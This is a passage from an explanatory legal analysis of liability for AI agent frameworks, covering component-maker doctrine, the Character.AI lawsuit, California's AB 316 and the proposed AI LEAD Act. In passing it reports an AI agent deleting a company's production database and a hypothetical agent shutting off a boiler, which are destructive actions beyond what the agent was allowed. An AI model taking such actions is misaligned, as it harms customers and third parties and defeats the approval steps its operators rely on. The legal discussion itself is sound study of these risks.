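Section 5 of the Restatement limits when the maker of a component is liable for the finished product. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) concerned a factory worker who lost three fingers and half a thumb in a metal press. Komatsu had made the press, which had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something blocks the beam. Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout of the production line to the factory's specifications. That layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the light curtain off.

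A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Tennessee judges whether state law recognised a special rule for component makers. They answered that it did, in the form of section 5. A company in the business of supplying components is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- the component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm;
- the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

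The Tennessee judges found that every court to face the question had adopted the doctrine. The main reason for it, given in comment a, is that suppliers would otherwise need the expertise to review every customer's products. The Florida Bar adds that the supplier of a sound component generally has no duty to warn about the finished product's dangers. However, Fischer (2002), a law professor at the University of Missouri, writes that the cases often appear "confused and contradictory".

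If the kit had asked for approval by default and the contractor had switched this off, the maintainer would be in much the same position as Komatsu. In the heating example, however, the kit was more like a press delivered with its light curtain already off, so the neighbour could argue that the kit itself was defective.

LangChain's serialization flaw is a clearer example of a defective component, because LangChain's own code treated ordinary data as a LangChain object. The STDIO transport is a harder case, because a claimant would have to show that a restricted version was a reasonable alternative even though it would break some programs.

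Under comment e, a supplier substantially participates if it designs a part specifically for the customer's product, helps modify the product to accept the part, or plays a substantial role in choosing the part. Technical services or advice are not enough on their own. A maintainer could therefore answer the contractor's questions without becoming liable for the heating agent, but would probably become liable if it sent engineers to design the agent. This rule may discourage commercial maintainers from giving close help to customers who need it.

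### Google and Character.AI

The best-known American ruling on a component maker in an AI case came in a lawsuit over the chatbot app Character.AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with the app's characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier developed a language model called LaMDA.

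On 21 May, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the order did not establish any wrongdoing.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court accepted this argument in part, finding that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided computing power that the product could not have existed without. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker that substantially participated in integrating its component into the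 app.

The allegation about computing power only weakly supports that conclusion, because comment e excludes technical services on their own. The order cites a case in which a court found no substantial participation by a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The allegations about the model's origin are more important. Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

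The court's treatment of published technology would help some maintainers more than others. An organisation that published only the MCP specification could argue that it had described a technique and had not supplied a component. The maintainers of the official kits could not easily argue this, because developers install their code and run it inside a product.

The court also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models, and on services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies. Routine services would not have been enough. A maintainer that offers the same framework to everyone should therefore be hard to sue on this theory, even if it has received reports like OX Security's.

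The order left open whether a chatbot's output is speech that the First Amendment protects. No jury considered the facts. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The order can persuade other courts but does not bind them. As of December 2026, no reported American decision appears to have applied section 5 to an agent framework.

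### Obstacles for an injured person

The neighbour would first have to persuade the court that the agent or the kit is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other things that people distribute and use similarly. American courts have usually refused to apply product liability to words and ideas. In Garcia's case, the court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. It drew on a Florida ruling about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the company's app had distracted the driver. The heating agent seems an easier case, since the harm came from an action, not from anything the neighbour read.

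Section 5 also applies only to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing" components, which probably excludes volunteers. But the Restatement includes businesses that provide a product to promote some other commercial activity. That could cover a company such as LangChain.

The MIT licence provides software "as is" and disclaims liability in both contract and tort. The neighbour never accepted that licence, so it should not defeat the neighbour's claim. The licence is a much greater problem for the contractor, who accepted its terms by using the kit. If the contractor compensates the neighbour and then seeks part of the money from the maintainer, the maintainer can cite those terms.

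The maintainer could also argue that professional developers know the danger. Suppliers generally have no duty to warn of obvious risks, and many states relax the duty when the buyer is an expert. Any programmer knows that a command to run a program will run it, but OX Security's disclosures suggest that many developers did not notice that outsiders could choose the program. And under the Restatement, an obvious danger counts against a design claim but does not automatically defeat it.

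### Why contracts would decide most of PocketOS's claim

The neighbour's furniture is physical property, whereas PocketOS's loss, once Railway had restored the database, was mainly financial.

Under the economic loss rule, a business usually cannot recover purely financial losses through tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs outside contracts. The details differ by state. The US Supreme Court gave the classic explanation in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about ship turbines whose defective parts had damaged only the turbines. The Court held that a commercial buyer should rely on its contract in such a case, because the buyer can negotiate a warranty or insure the product.

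PocketOS could try to avoid the rule by arguing that the agent destroyed other property. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J. M. Martinac* (1997), another maritime case, a defective fishing boat sank, and the Supreme Court treated the net and small boat added by its first owner as other property. By analogy, PocketOS's records were separate from the software that deleted them. But a state court would first have to accept that data is property for this purpose. Even then, the car rental companies mainly lost time, and most had probably never dealt with Railway or with Cursor's maker, Anysphere.

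PocketOS would therefore have to rely on its contracts with Railway and Anysphere, and the rental companies on theirs with PocketOS. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over the past year and exclude lost profits. For example, if PocketOS paid a supplier $200 a month and lost $50,000 (both figures are invented), a 12-month limit would cap its recovery at $2,400, even if the supplier had been careless. Courts in many states refuse to enforce such limits in cases of gross negligence or fraud.

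Contract law also changes which facts matter. The passage about "Destructive Guardrails" that Crane quotes from Cursor's documentation might be evidence of a broken promise, unless Anysphere's terms excluded such promises. It would matter much less whether Railway could have delayed the deletion cheaply. Small customers rarely negotiate these terms, so the terms reflect who had more bargaining power and may have little to do with who could best have prevented the loss.

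The economic loss rule has exceptions, and a federal court has let people whose data was stolen pursue negligence claims against Snowflake. Tenants whose bank details leaked would therefore have a better chance in tort than PocketOS.

### California's ban on one defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

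AB 316 does not define "modified", so even a small change may count. This seldom matters, because a company that runs a modified AI has also "used" it. The definition of AI matters more for maintainers, since it covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which a framework without a model does not do. A court could still treat the whole agent as the AI and the maintainer as one of its developers.

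In a California court, the property firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent turned off the boiler on its own. It could still present evidence that the contractor was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The foreseeability argument is similar to the banned defence, so courts will have to distinguish the two.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise be. In a letter on the University of San Diego's website (2025), supporters described it as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be. In the PocketOS dispute, PocketOS used the agent, so under AB 316 it could not blame the agent's autonomy if a rental company sued it in California. Railway neither built nor used the agent, so the law would not have prevented it from repeating its complaint about a "rogue customer AI".

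Congress may override some state laws on AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a bill that would suspend state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. AB 316 would probably survive this bill, since it deals with lawsuits after harm has occurred. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that could be a greater threat to AB 316, because it would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws.

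### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would turn much of the Restatement's doctrine into federal law for AI systems. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. For design claims, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

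The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that merely facilitates an action, so most agent frameworks would probably qualify. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system. The bill makes no exception for free software, so an unpaid volunteer could be a developer. The contractor would be the developer of the heating agent and a deployer of the kit.

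A deployer becomes liable as a developer after a "substantial modification". This is a deliberate change that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. A change that only reduces risk does not count. The definition would apply to the contractor's choices roughly as follows:

| What the contractor does | Would it be a substantial modification? |
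|---|---|
| Turns on a dangerous function with the kit's own switch | Probably not, because the maintainer anticipated it |
| Rewrites the kit to remove an approval step | Uncertain, because the MIT licence authorises any alteration |
| Turns a kit sold only for drafting letters into a boiler controller | Probably |
| Adds an approval step | No, because it only reduces risk |

These results differ sharply from LangChain's rules on vulnerability reports. Under the bill, LangChain could not treat `allow_dangerous_requests` as a change that shifted responsibility to the developer, but it could still argue that the switch made its design reasonable and its warning adequate.

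The bill would also remove some obstacles in existing law. It counts financial injury as harm, and makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, so an "as is" clause would protect a maintainer much less. But PocketOS might not be able to sue under the bill. Although the bill refers to harm to businesses, its section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general.

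If the neighbour sued both the property firm and the contractor, the court would have to dismiss the firm from the case as long as the contractor could pay and the firm had not substantially modified or misused the agent. If the contractor was insolvent, the firm could be liable in its place, so a small developer's bankruptcy would be less likely to leave the neighbour uncompensated.

The bill has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page shows it in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk still listed it as "introduced" in late August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

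Other members of Congress have since proposed narrower or overlapping rules. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) says an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. A deletion like PocketOS's might not qualify, since the agent used a valid token and nobody set out to break in. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

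### Three ways to divide liability

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a Senate hearing to make AI developers strictly liable, which means liable even if they took every reasonable care (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Strict liability would spare the neighbour from proving what a developer should have done differently, and would give developers a reason to look for dangers that courts and regulators have not yet noticed. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects that courts cannot know enough to weigh the full consequences of strict liability, and warns in a passage quoted by JURIST that it could discourage the use of AI systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial". This objection applies with more force to frameworks than to models, because the maintainer of a free framework cannot add the expected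 cost of accidents to its price as a model company can.

A second approach is to judge each party by what it knew and controlled, as Reed and colleagues propose. It fits agents well because it can hold responsible both a contractor who connects a boiler without a confirmation step and a maintainer who keeps a needlessly dangerous default. But it is hard on the injured person, who has to reconstruct the decisions of several companies from records those companies hold. It could also reward a maintainer for giving up control, for example by removing an approval step and calling approval the developer's job. Courts can limit that by asking what a party was able to control. In Garcia's case, the Florida court found a possible duty because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk and were "in a position to control" it.

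Others would protect open-source authors from liability. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 called for placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, not on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. Volunteers who faced lawsuits over other people's products might stop publishing, and everyone who relied on their code would be worse off. However, a blanket exemption would also protect wealthy companies that publish free kits for commercial reasons. Congress could limit the exemption to maintainers who earn nothing from their kits, but courts would then have to decide, as European courts will, whether a company with a paid platform earns anything from its free kit.
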